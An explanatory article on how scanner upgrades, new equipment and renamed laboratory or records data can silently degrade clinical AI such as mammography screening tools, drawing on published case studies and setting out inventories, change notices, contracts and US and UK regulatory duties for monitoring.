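# Preventing clinical AI failures after software and equipment changes: monitoring and human oversight

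## How an update or new equipment can break a working clinical AI

Clinical AI is machine-learning software whose output informs the diagnosis, triage or treatment of patients. Hospitals use it, for example, to read scans or to estimate a patient's risk from laboratory results. The software is trained on past cases, and its maker tests it on data from particular scanners, laboratories and record systems. Hospitals continue to replace and upgrade their equipment and software long after buying the AI. Such a change can suddenly make an accurate AI inaccurate, even though nobody has altered the AI itself.

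### A screening service with an AI

As an example, an invented breast screening service has five mammography machines (breast X-ray machines). Each machine takes 800 screens a month, where a screen is one woman's set of images. About 8 in every 1,000 screens come from a woman with breast cancer.

The images go to the AI, which returns a score that is higher when it estimates that disease is more likely. The service has set a fixed threshold, or operating point, and the AI flags every screen that scores at or above it. A radiologist then reads the images alongside the AI's result and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. The AI's flag rate, the share of screens it flags, is normally 11%, or 88 screens a month on each machine and 440 across the service.

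Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the AI flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so whoever sets it is choosing between more missed cases and more false alarms. False alarms can lead to needless recalls. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study, links such recalls to anxiety and higher costs, and notes that they may discourage women from attending the next screening round.

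The AI in this service is a locked model, meaning that it changes only when its maker releases a new version. The data it receives can still change, however, and this can change its scores and accuracy. Any such change over time is called drift.

### What changes, and who hears of it

Replaced equipment is the hardest change to overlook, since the hospital orders and pays for it. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) covered six sites of a Swiss screening programme over two years, and one of them changed its machine in that time. A hospital that buys a new machine may well not know how many images from that model of machine the AI's maker used in training.

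Software upgrades to existing machines are harder to follow. A mammography machine's software normally reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye before passing the image on. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies mostly build their products on these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones for long. The equipment manufacturer writes the processing software, and the AI's maker has little say in how it changes. The hospital will usually know that an upgrade has taken place, but the manufacturer's notes do not always cover everything that changed. Past upgrades to Hologic machines have raised the X-ray dose for small breasts, altered the look of the skin edge and changed the brightness of implants.

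Mackenzie and colleagues also found that, among 498 machines in the United Kingdom, each model had between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use within 14 months. Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard dose, because the manufacturer's engineer adjusts this setting at the clinic's request. The audit relied on settings stored with test images and did not measure any AI's output, so it doesn't show how much of this variation affects an AI.

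An AI's maker would normally announce a new version as a product release. Even an improved version scores some cases differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one commercial product on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening exams. The share of exams given the top score changed little, from 10.1% with the old version to 10.7% with the new one. But of the 737 cancers that screening had found, 58 moved into the top score and 11 dropped out of it.

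Changes to the records system or the laboratory can also break a clinical AI, such as when someone renames a test, reports it in new units, or replaces one diagnosis code with another. The hospital's own staff or their contractor control these changes, and they may tell the doctors who read the results. They have no particular reason to think of an AI that uses the same data, so the people responsible for it can easily be the last to hear.

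Some hospitals also use a model hosted by an outside supplier, who can replace it without the hospital installing anything. Whether the hospital is told depends largely on the contract. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an early example. Researchers asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, a set of radiology examination questions and repeated them several months later. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Part of that figure may be chance, because a language model's answers can vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed. A user who sees only the answers has trouble telling this variation from the effect of an update.

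### Sudden technical changes and slow ones

Most of these changes alter the data but not the patients. The same woman's breasts would produce different images on the old and new mammography machines. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls this acquisition shift, a change in P(X|Z), the probability of getting a particular image X from a patient's true anatomy Z. If the service begins to invite older women, P(Z) changes instead, which is population shift. If cancer becomes more common, the change is in P(Y), where Y is the answer that the AI should give, such as cancer or no cancer. This is prevalence shift.

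Medical practice also changes. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, give the example of new treatment guidelines, which can alter the link between a patient's measurements and later outcomes.

The practical difference is mostly timing. A software upgrade happens on a specific date and often affects only one of several machines, whereas changes in patients and practice tend to happen over months or years across the whole service. Guan and colleagues describe seven models for predicting acute kidney injury that, over nine years, kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, while the risks they predicted increasingly differed from actual outcomes. However, X-ray detectors also age slowly, and an epidemic can change a hospital's patients within weeks.

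### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

This kind of AI ranks cases from least to most suspicious, then uses a threshold to divide them into two groups. A technical change can leave the ranking intact but make the threshold divide the cases in the wrong place.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC combines results from all thresholds, it cannot show that the threshold in use is no longer the right one.

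Suppose the invented service has 1,000 screens, 8 of them with cancer, and that when they are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, the cancers are at positions 2, 7, 15, 28, 45, 70, 104 and 240. Pairing each cancer with each healthy screen gives 8 × 992 = 7,936 pairs, and the cancer has the higher score in 7,461 of them. The AUC is therefore 7,461 / 7,936, or 0.94. The threshold is a score of 60, which falls just after position 110, so the AI flags seven of the cancers and 103 healthy screens.

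Now the manufacturer upgrades the image processing, which makes the images sharper. People outside the company that makes the AI can't easily tell which image features affect its scores, but suppose that crisper edges raise them slightly. Scores then rise for every woman, whether or not she is ill, and a screen that would have scored 50 now scores 62. The screens stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the threshold is still 60, so many more screens now score above it, 330 in all. An upgrade that softened the images could instead leave only 30 above the threshold.

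| Scores after the upgrade | Screens flagged | Cancers flagged (of 8) | Healthy screens flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 110 | 7 | 103 | 87.5% | 89.6% | 0.94 |
| Shifted upward | 330 | 8 | 322 | 100% | 67.5% | 0.94 |
| Shifted downward | 30 | 4 | 26 | 50% | 97.4% | 0.94 |

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) produced this effect with real mammograms. They trained a model to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine so that sensitivity equalled specificity. Then they ran it on roughly 4,000 cases from each of three other manufacturers' machines. The model maintained its AUC on all three, but its sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced.

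The damage was severe on the IMS Giotto machine, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295. Automatically realigning the scores, without changing their order, raised the index to 0.651, so the model could already tell the cases apart. The same correction barely changed the index on the Siemens and GE machines, because the model had gained about as much in either sensitivity or specificity as it had lost in the other, a shift that a single summary figure can hide.

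The team also imitated a processing upgrade by sharpening the images from one machine partway through a simulated run of weekly screening. The balance shifted suddenly and substantially. Because this was a research model and an artificial upgrade, the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen with any particular product, but the mechanism should apply to any AI that compares a score with a fixed threshold.

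### Too many flags, or too few

An upward shift is hard to miss. If it affects one of the service's five machines, that machine goes from 88 flags a month to 264. Radiologists see one normal screen after another that the AI has marked as suspicious, and somebody complains. An upgrade in Aberdeen had this effect on a commercial product. The extra flags waste reading time and lead to needless recalls if the radiologists go along with them.

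A downward shift reduces the number of flags, and the drop is easy to miss. Flags from the same machine fall from 88 a month to 24, but the flag rate of the whole service falls only from 11% to 9.4%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation. Each month, two or three women screened on that machine have a cancer that the AI would have flagged before and now misses. The radiologist may still see it. If not, it may be found only months or years later, as an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screening rounds). The harm depends on how much the service relies on the AI, and is greatest where unflagged screens get less human attention.

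Low scores occurred in practice in the Swiss programme, where Blum and colleagues ran a commercial AI over 22,673 past mammograms. The single threshold that worked best overall was 23 on a scale of 0 to 100. At that threshold, the AI flagged 23.5% of screens from the Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from the Philips machines, where the median score was only 3. Sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. The AI would have missed 16 cancers that radiologists had found, and 12 of them came from the Philips machines, which had taken a quarter of the images.

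Neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference beforehand. Blum and colleagues worry that a reader used to the other machines might dismiss a suspicious finding because of a low score. Their study compared machines side by side, and the exact sensitivity on Philips images is uncertain because only 35 of the cancers came from them. Still, a clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the same threshold could expect a similar drop from the first day.

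### Failures that a new threshold cannot mend

Sometimes a change makes the AI worse at ranking screens by risk. If new image processing smooths away the fine specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, the affected screens rank lower and mix with the healthy ones. The AUC falls, and changing the threshold can't recover the lost information.

Something similar may have been part of the problem with the Philips machines. A separate threshold of 16 raised sensitivity on them to 77.1%, still well below the 87.8% on Siemens and 90.5% on GE machines with thresholds chosen the same way. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, and suggest that a programme might have to stop using an AI on some machines.

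Models that use laboratory results and records are vulnerable to simpler errors. If a laboratory switches its creatinine results (a measure of kidney function) from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a normal value of 1.0 becomes 88. A model built for the old unit will treat this as severe kidney failure. A missing value can be worse than an absurd one, because software often fills the gap with a default, and the model keeps producing ordinary-looking scores that are based partly on that default instead of the patient's data.

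Many such changes do no visible harm. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. While the model was running, an update to the records system changed medication names, and the laboratory expanded the test to cover more genes. During this live use, the model's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 on older data. The margin of error ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

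Finally, the AI may stop receiving or accepting cases. One Swiss site had a machine that was incompatible with the AI until September 2023, so Blum and colleagues had to leave out all 4,256 of that machine's examinations. The AI failed to process another 485 for other technical reasons or because images were missing. Gaps like these are easy to overlook. If the AI rejected every screen from one of the invented service's five machines without an alert, the flag rate among the remaining screens would still be 11%. Only the number of screens scored that month would reveal the problem, because it would be 3,200 instead of 4,000.

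*A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes two such failures at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. An automatic alert picked out people with a positive antibody test and entered them in a trial of the team's model, which estimates the risk of autoimmune disease in such people. In December 2023 part of a laboratory machine broke, and an outside laboratory took over measuring antibody levels. It sent its results as PDF files, which the alert could not read, so staff had to enter 305 people by hand over about eight weeks. Four months after the breakdown, Vanderbilt's laboratory moved to a new building and the test got a new name and identifier, which caused the alert to miss another 82 people. The team caught both failures on the first day because a team member checked the list of new entries daily and saw that it had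 stopped growing.

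## Documented failures after equipment and data-system changes

Vanderbilt's team could identify the exact dates of its two failures. Most other documented cases are less clear-cut because researchers found them in old data long after the change. One of these cases, from the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, is the fullest account of an upgrade disrupting a commercial AI.

### The Aberdeen study

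In a study published in 2023, the researchers collected past screens from April 2016 to March 2019. They ran the images through Mia, a Kheiron Medical Technologies product that scores each screen from 0 to 1. They excluded the 3.9% of screens that Kheiron advises leaving out, and 55,916 remained. Five Hologic machines of the same model took all the images, and the researchers knew of no differences between them. They used one version of the AI throughout.

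The first problem, which was unrelated to any upgrade, was that Mia's preset threshold of 0.1117 flagged 47.7% of the screens, whereas Aberdeen's radiologists had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the screens well, with an AUC of 0.95, but earlier evaluations had covered only other models of machine, including an older Hologic one. The researchers therefore gave Kheiron a sample of screens with known outcomes, which the company used to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for Aberdeen.

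The monthly flag rates jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different time. The different dates suggested that the cause was the machines rather than the women who came for screening. The researchers checked the image headers, which are data attached to each image that include the machine's software version, and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept version 1.7 for the whole period.

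Mia's monthly flag rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% with version 1.7 to between 23.8% and 38.6% with version 1.8, roughly three times as high. Some of the monthly samples are small (the highest rate was 86 flags among 223 screens), but the two ranges are far apart.

The radiologists' results barely changed. The monthly recall rate of the first reader, the radiologist who reads each screening exam first, ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. The first reader's sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly. A service that monitored only its radiologists' recall rate would therefore have had no sign that the images had changed in a way that affected an AI.

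Other research also suggests that people and AI respond to different features of an image. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covered 28,278 mammograms and found that higher X-ray exposure was associated with lower specificity for a combination of AI models, but found no detectable association for radiologists. In Aberdeen, nobody identified which feature of the new images raised the scores, though the upgrade included several enhancements that might have.

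No single threshold suited both versions of the machine's software, so Kheiron calculated one of 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and one of 0.4319 for images taken after it. Only 66 of the 450 cancers found by screening came from after the upgrade, a small number for setting a threshold, and the researchers supplied 35 more from one of the upgraded machines. They then tested the new thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them.

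| | Screens flagged or recalled | Cancers flagged or recalled (of 303) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold for each software version | 13.0% | 277 | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 86.1% | 95.2% |

Compared with the preset threshold, the new pair of thresholds produced 16,033 fewer flags but missed 21 more cancers. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. Its flag rate of 13.0% was still above the 9% recall rate that the United Kingdom accepts when two people read each screen. The researchers concluded that the product would work best alongside a human reader.

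The researchers in this study ran the AI on stored images, and no woman was recalled because of it. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, wrongly describes the study as a failure in live use, in which an upgrade tripled the flag rate to nearly 50%. That figure is the 47.7% flag rate across the whole dataset at the preset threshold. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens came from after an upgrade, so even if Mia had flagged all of them, it must also have flagged more than a third of the earlier screens to reach 47.7%.

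Aberdeen had two separate problems: its threshold was wrong for its machines from the beginning, and an upgrade later made a corrected threshold wrong again. A check at installation would catch the first problem but not the second. Since the AI was not in use at the time, the study can't show how quickly a working clinic would have noticed the extra flags.

### Renamed data in hospital records

A larger loss of accuracy appeared in records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. In 2008 its intensive care units replaced their records system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that had learned to use item 211 would no longer receive heart rates, even though nurses were still measuring them.

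Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how this would affect several common types of model. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on the new one. The models that used the original identifiers got rapidly worse in 2008. In the worst case, the AUC fell by 0.29, more than half the distance between perfect ranking (1.0) and guessing (0.5).

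Most of the models were slow to recover even when they were retrained every year on data that included records from the new system. The one that began to recover, a type designed to handle missing values, needed about two years of new data.

A translation table helped far more. It grouped the 181 original laboratory tests and vital signs into 68 categories by clinical meaning, so that both heart-rate items fed the same input. The largest fall in AUC for the same type of model was then 0.06. For a second task, predicting which patients would stay more than three days, grouping reduced the fall from 0.10 to 0.03. This suggests that the new labels caused most of the loss, and changes in patients or treatment caused less of it.

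Nestor and colleagues published their finding 11 years after the switch. Many researchers had used the same records by then, but the public version disguises dates to protect patients' privacy, so they had trained and tested their models on a mix of cases from before and after the switch. Such a test can't reveal a failure that begins on a particular date. Nestor and colleagues could look for one because they had special permission to see the year of each stay.

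A second case involves the same hospital, although the available account is second-hand. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm was trained on intensive care data from 2008 to 2010 and at first had an AUC of 0.73. By the end of 2015, its AUC was below 0.60. The article attributes the decline to the hospital's switch that year from the international diagnosis codes ICD-9 to their successor, ICD-10. But it also reports that the first signs of trouble appeared only a few years after the training period, so the new codes may explain only the last part of the decline.

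Mayo Clinic in Minnesota provides better evidence about a system in live use. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes Control Tower, a model that estimates which inpatients at two hospitals need palliative care. One of its 126 inputs is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The team noticed an apparent gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which occurred because the clinics had adopted a new laboratory code that did not exist in the training data.

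The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the troponin input. Their log records the date of the fix, 30 July 2021, but not when the problem began. The decline was gradual, which is a reason not to rely too much on the rule that technical changes are sudden. If an old code gradually goes out of use, the data can look as though doctors are slowly changing their habits.

Other problems in the log were more sudden. The model produced errors after an upgrade to the hospital's records system in April 2021. In November 2022 someone restructured a database of diagnosis codes, which broke one of the model's queries. In April 2023 an unintended change to a data format caused another error. Faust and colleagues could not measure how much any of these problems reduced the model's accuracy, because they had never built the data feed needed to identify which patients went on to receive palliative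 care. They monitored the model's scores instead, which stayed mostly steady over two years.

### New test kits, slide scanners and glucose sensors

When a laboratory changes its reagents or analyser, a test's results can shift even though its name, code and unit stay the same. Unlike renaming a test, this leaves no gap in the data. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new reagent batches and new analysers among the reasons a model's incoming data may change.

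*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli healthcare provider, began using a new kit in March 2023 to measure lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that rises in the blood when tissue is damaged. Checks on one model's incoming data revealed the shift a few months later, in the middle of the year. There was no demonstrated harm to the model's final score. An input can change visibly without affecting patients if it has too little weight in the model.

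In pathology, the equivalent of a new mammography machine is a new slide scanner, which turns a glass slide of tissue into a digital image. Different makes reproduce colour differently. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and tumours that resemble them, isolated this effect by scanning the same slides on three makes of scanner. The slides came from eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, and a single hospital had stained them all.

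The researchers then built classifiers on several foundation models, large general-purpose models already trained by others. Classifiers built on four of these models lost noticeable accuracy when they were trained on slides from a Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech scanner and tested on slides from an Aperio scanner. Those built on two others, TITAN and UNI-v2, remained accurate whichever scanner the training images came from. The effect of a new scanner therefore depends heavily on the AI, and a hospital can't assume that its own product will respond like one it has read about. This was a planned experiment rather than an incident, and it didn't measure how long a pathology department would take to notice a loss of accuracy.

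The evidence on wearable monitors is also experimental. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) studied a model for people with type 1 diabetes. The model uses glucose readings taken every five minutes by a sensor under the skin to predict whether the level will become potentially dangerous (below 70 milligrams per decilitre) within the next hour. It flagged 89.6% of these episodes in advance, with a specificity of 84.5%.

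People replace such sensors every week or two, and no two sensors read exactly alike. Historically, readings could be off by as much as 50 milligrams per decilitre. Leung and colleagues imitated a change of sensor by shifting 100,000 real readings up or down by a fixed amount. When they added 20, sensitivity fell significantly, but the AUC showed no notable drop. A true level of 75 would reach the model as 95, which seems safe, so the model would miss some of the episodes it should have predicted. The invented screening service showed the same pattern after a downward shift. An error of 5 in either direction changed sensitivity and specificity by up to about 10 percentage points. The team calls this mild, but it could matter to a patient who depends on the warnings.

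Random errors had a different effect. When the team randomly varied each reading by around 5%, the average hardly changed, but the readings jumped up and down. Many of these jumps looked like sudden drops in glucose, so the model predicted far too many episodes and its specificity fell sharply. A hospital or manufacturer that compared only the average readings of an old and a new sensor would miss this problem.

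### How often such failures happen

Nobody knows how often a change in equipment or data breaks a clinical AI. An estimate would need the number of changes and the number that caused harm, and hospitals rarely record either in a form that others can combine. Noori and colleagues point out that there is no widely adopted standard even for recording each use of an AI in clinical care.

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, MAUDE, of reports of problems with medical devices. The FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI by August 2024, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that it is unclear how well the database captures the problems particular to them. Broad categories are part of the difficulty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the reports into 27 types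 of problem, one of which covers software. A report that an AI had begun to flag too many scans would probably go in the software category, whether the cause was a fault in the AI or new software on the scanner.

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, gathers the available figures. Of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% described harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. Manufacturers or regulators had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%). These percentages are shares of reports and of products, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per patient or per upgrade. They also don't separate failures that began with a change in other equipment from ordinary software defects.

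The reports also depend on somebody recognising a problem and deciding to write about it. Hospitals in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, but reporting lesser problems is mostly voluntary. In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to report any incident that injured or nearly injured someone, or that affected a diagnosis or treatment, but only encourages them to share their audit results with other hospitals.

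Missed disease is especially likely to go unreported. A woman whose cancer the AI failed to flag after an upgrade may be diagnosed at a different clinic, whose staff have little reason to ask which software the mammography machine was running when she was screened. If the AI raises extra flags and radiologists dismiss them, there may be no injury to report. Published studies have a different bias, because researchers are more likely to write up a dramatic failure than an upgrade that changed nothing.

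Mayo Clinic's log for Control Tower, which has 14 entries between August 2019 and May 2023, comes closest to a count of problems in a single system. Most entries are brief technical faults, such as an overloaded database or an expired certificate, and only a few involve a change to the data. Even so, they suggest that a model with many inputs will be disrupted every few months. The true number is probably higher, because Faust and colleagues assembled the log from old emails and present it as only a sample.

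## Who must record, announce and monitor a change

Mayo Clinic's team had to reconstruct past changes from old emails. A hospital can avoid this by keeping an inventory of its AI systems and of the equipment and software that supply data to each one. Before upgrading a scanner or retiring a laboratory code, staff can also check the inventory to see which AI systems depend on that scanner or code.

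### What an inventory should contain

Great Britain makes part of this inventory a legal duty. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) came into force on 1 October 2024. They widened the legal meaning of "equipment" to include software that directly helps staff to interpret the result of an X-ray or other radiation exposure. An AI that flags suspicious mammograms fits that description. The inventory must give five details for each piece of software:

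- the name of the software company
- the brand name
- the current version
- the year of original installation
- the year in which the current version went into clinical use.

SoR, the professional body for radiographers in the United Kingdom, points out that the employer must keep this list up to date. It also considers that software cannot be the "operator", the legal term for whoever carries out a practical part of an exposure, including its interpretation. A member of staff therefore remains responsible for the reading, whatever the AI flags.

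These five details would not have explained the jumps in Aberdeen, where the key evidence was the date of each machine's upgrade. A list of only the current version and a year doesn't include those dates, and the amendment doesn't require employers to record which machines send data to which AI. The amendment also doesn't cover AI that works on laboratory results, ultrasound or magnetic resonance scans, because these don't involve ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that departments list their other AI devices as well.

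A more useful inventory would add the following.

| | What the regulations require for software | What would help to trace a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The current one | Every earlier one too |
| Date | The year | The exact day, for each machine |
| Data sources | Nothing | The serial number and software version of each machine, or the codes and units of each laboratory test |
| Settings | Nothing | The threshold in use, and who chose it |
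| People | The company's name | A named contact at each supplier and in the hospital |

For the invented screening service, this means one entry for the AI, linked to five machines, each with its own history. A model with 126 inputs, such as Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, would take much longer to document. But the laboratory staff who adopted the new troponin code could then have searched the list and found that a model used the old one.

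### Reading version numbers from image headers

People forget to update lists, and medical imaging offers a partial remedy. Most scanners save their images in a standard format called DICOM, whose headers have fields for the manufacturer, model, serial number and software version. The Aberdeen researchers read the headers long after the upgrades, but a hospital could do so every night, with a short program that works as follows:

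1. It reads the serial number and software version from each new image.
2. It compares that version with the last one in the inventory for the same serial number.
3. If the two differ, it adds the new version and the date to the inventory and emails the person responsible for the AI.

Each machine in the invented service takes about 40 screens per working day, so the program would report an upgrade after roughly 40 screens with the new software. It would also report a new machine, because its serial number would be missing from the inventory.

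The method has gaps. The software field is optional for many types of image, and manufacturers fill it in differently. An engineer can also change a setting without changing the version number, as may well happen with the adjustable dose on Siemens machines. Laboratory results have no reliable equivalent of the image header. Because the program detects a change only once patients' images are arriving, it can serve as a backup when a notice is missed but can't replace notices.

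### How a notice should travel

For a routine scanner upgrade, the manufacturer's engineer agrees a date with whoever manages the hospital's scanners. Medical physics staff, who check radiation dose and image quality, may test the scanner afterwards. The IT department may hear of the upgrade only if it affects the network. They can all do their jobs properly without anyone telling the AI's supplier or the radiologist who leads on the AI.

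The Royal College recommends that departments involve medical physics, clinical engineering and IT in monitoring, and name one person to take responsibility for it and report regularly to the clinical director. That person is the obvious choice to receive every notice of a change and pass it on.

| Who | What they should pass on | Where the notice gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | The machines affected, the old and new versions, the date and any change to the images | The release notes reach only the equipment manager, or leave out details |
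| Medical physics | Test results, and any visible change in the images | The machine passes its tests, so there seems to be nothing to report |
| IT | Changes to data feeds, image archives and hosted software | Staff close the job once the images arrive |
| AI supplier | Whether it has tested the new version, and whether the threshold still applies | Nobody has told the supplier about the upgrade |
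| Clinical lead | Whether to go ahead, and what the readers need to know | The lead first hears of the upgrade when readers complain |

When people are told about a change matters as much as who is told. If the AI supplier hears of an upgrade a month ahead, it has time to say whether it has tested the new version, but if it hears a week afterwards, the hospital has already used the AI on about 200 screens from that machine. As a simple safeguard, the equipment manager could wait to confirm the engineer's visit until the named person has the supplier's answer. When an urgent repair or security fix can't wait for that answer, the hospital should send the notice on the same day and watch the AI's results more closely.

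When the AI itself is updated, its supplier informs the hospital. The notice may have to go through another company, because many hospitals run several AI products on a shared platform. The Royal College notes that the platform's supplier may provide the performance dashboards and incident logs, and advises hospitals to settle which company does what.

### Questions and contracts

The Royal College has also published a list of questions for AI suppliers. Several of them concern changes:

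- How does the supplier manage software updates and tell customers about them?
- Does it test performance again after an update, or when new scanners or image processing come into use?
- Will it help the hospital to run its own tests after an update?
- How does it watch for drift?
- Does it collect incidents from all its sites and report them to customers?

The same scanner upgrade usually reaches hospitals at different times, so a supplier can use the first hospital's experience to warn the others.

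A supplier's assurance about updates is worth little unless it is also in the contract. A promise such as "We notify customers of major updates" lets the supplier decide which updates are major. A firmer clause would set a notice period, say who must be notified and require the supplier to list the scanner software versions on which it has tested each release. It could also stop the supplier from installing a new version remotely without the hospital's agreement.

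The College wrote its questions for suppliers of AI and AI platforms and has no matching list for scanner manufacturers. A hospital therefore needs a similar clause in its equipment maintenance contract, requiring advance notice of any change to image processing, including changes the manufacturer considers improvements. The best time to ask for this is before buying the machine, when the hospital has more bargaining power.

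### United States: change plans and incident reports

A manufacturer in the United States must generally apply to the FDA again before it makes a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For an AI that its maker expects to improve often, this would mean repeated applications. A predetermined change control plan avoids them, because the FDA reviews the future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

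- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, and how the device should perform after them.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will manage the data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks that it sets in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The manufacturer must follow its own protocol, and releasing an update that fails to reach the pass mark would deviate from the plan. A deviation generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover will probably need a new application.

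The guidance also recommends that the labelling mention the plan and warn users that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. The manufacturer should explain how it will announce each change, for example through a version history. The FDA also recommends that the public summary of the device describe the planned changes and the tests they must pass, so a hospital can read about them before it buys. These are recommendations, not legal requirements. The FDA issued a new final version of the guidance in August 2025, and its summary describes the same three parts.

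Such a plan does not cover a scanner upgrade, because it applies only to changes the AI's manufacturer makes to its own product, and another company controls the scanner's software. The AI's manufacturer can still plan its response. It could, for example, ask the FDA to authorise a method for setting a new threshold whenever a scanner's image processing changes. This would save time on the repair, but somebody would still have to notice the change and supply enough cases with known outcomes.

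Federal medical device reporting rules separately require manufacturers and hospitals to report incidents. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They have five working days when they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Under these rules, a hospital would not have to report a harmless surge in flags after an upgrade.

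The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published in January 2025, also gives broader advice on managing an AI device throughout its life. According to an FDA announcement, it covers design, development, deployment and maintenance. In July 2026 it was still a draft marked "not for implementation". The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its agenda for new guidance. Until the agency finishes it, a hospital can use ideas from the draft but can't hold a supplier to it.

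### The ECRI project

The FDA has begun to look for better evidence from hospitals. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the non-profit patient safety organisation ECRI, announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build the method, which should measure how a device performs over time in the places where clinicians use it.

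Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, so it is too early to judge whether the project will be large enough to detect the effect of a particular scanner upgrade. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has received the first ones. This may be useful sooner. A hospital that sees a sudden rise in flags could learn that another hospital saw the same thing after the same upgrade, if both include the software version in their reports.

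### Great Britain: surveillance by the manufacturer

Great Britain has stricter rules for manufacturers than it had two years ago. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) require the manufacturer of each device to run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk, and to analyse data on its performance and safety for as long as it is in use. The system must be based on a written plan that includes indicators and limits for when to reassess the risks, a way to handle complaints, and a process for communicating with users.

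The regulations took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA, the regulator for medicines and medical devices. This matches the draft regulations, which set the starting date at six months after the government made them, and the UK Parliament record, which dates the final text to 16 December 2024. The Royal College's guidance wrongly gives 1 October 2024, which is when the inventory rules began. The regulations apply to devices that reach the market or enter service on or after the starting date, so an AI that a hospital installed in early 2025 may not be covered.

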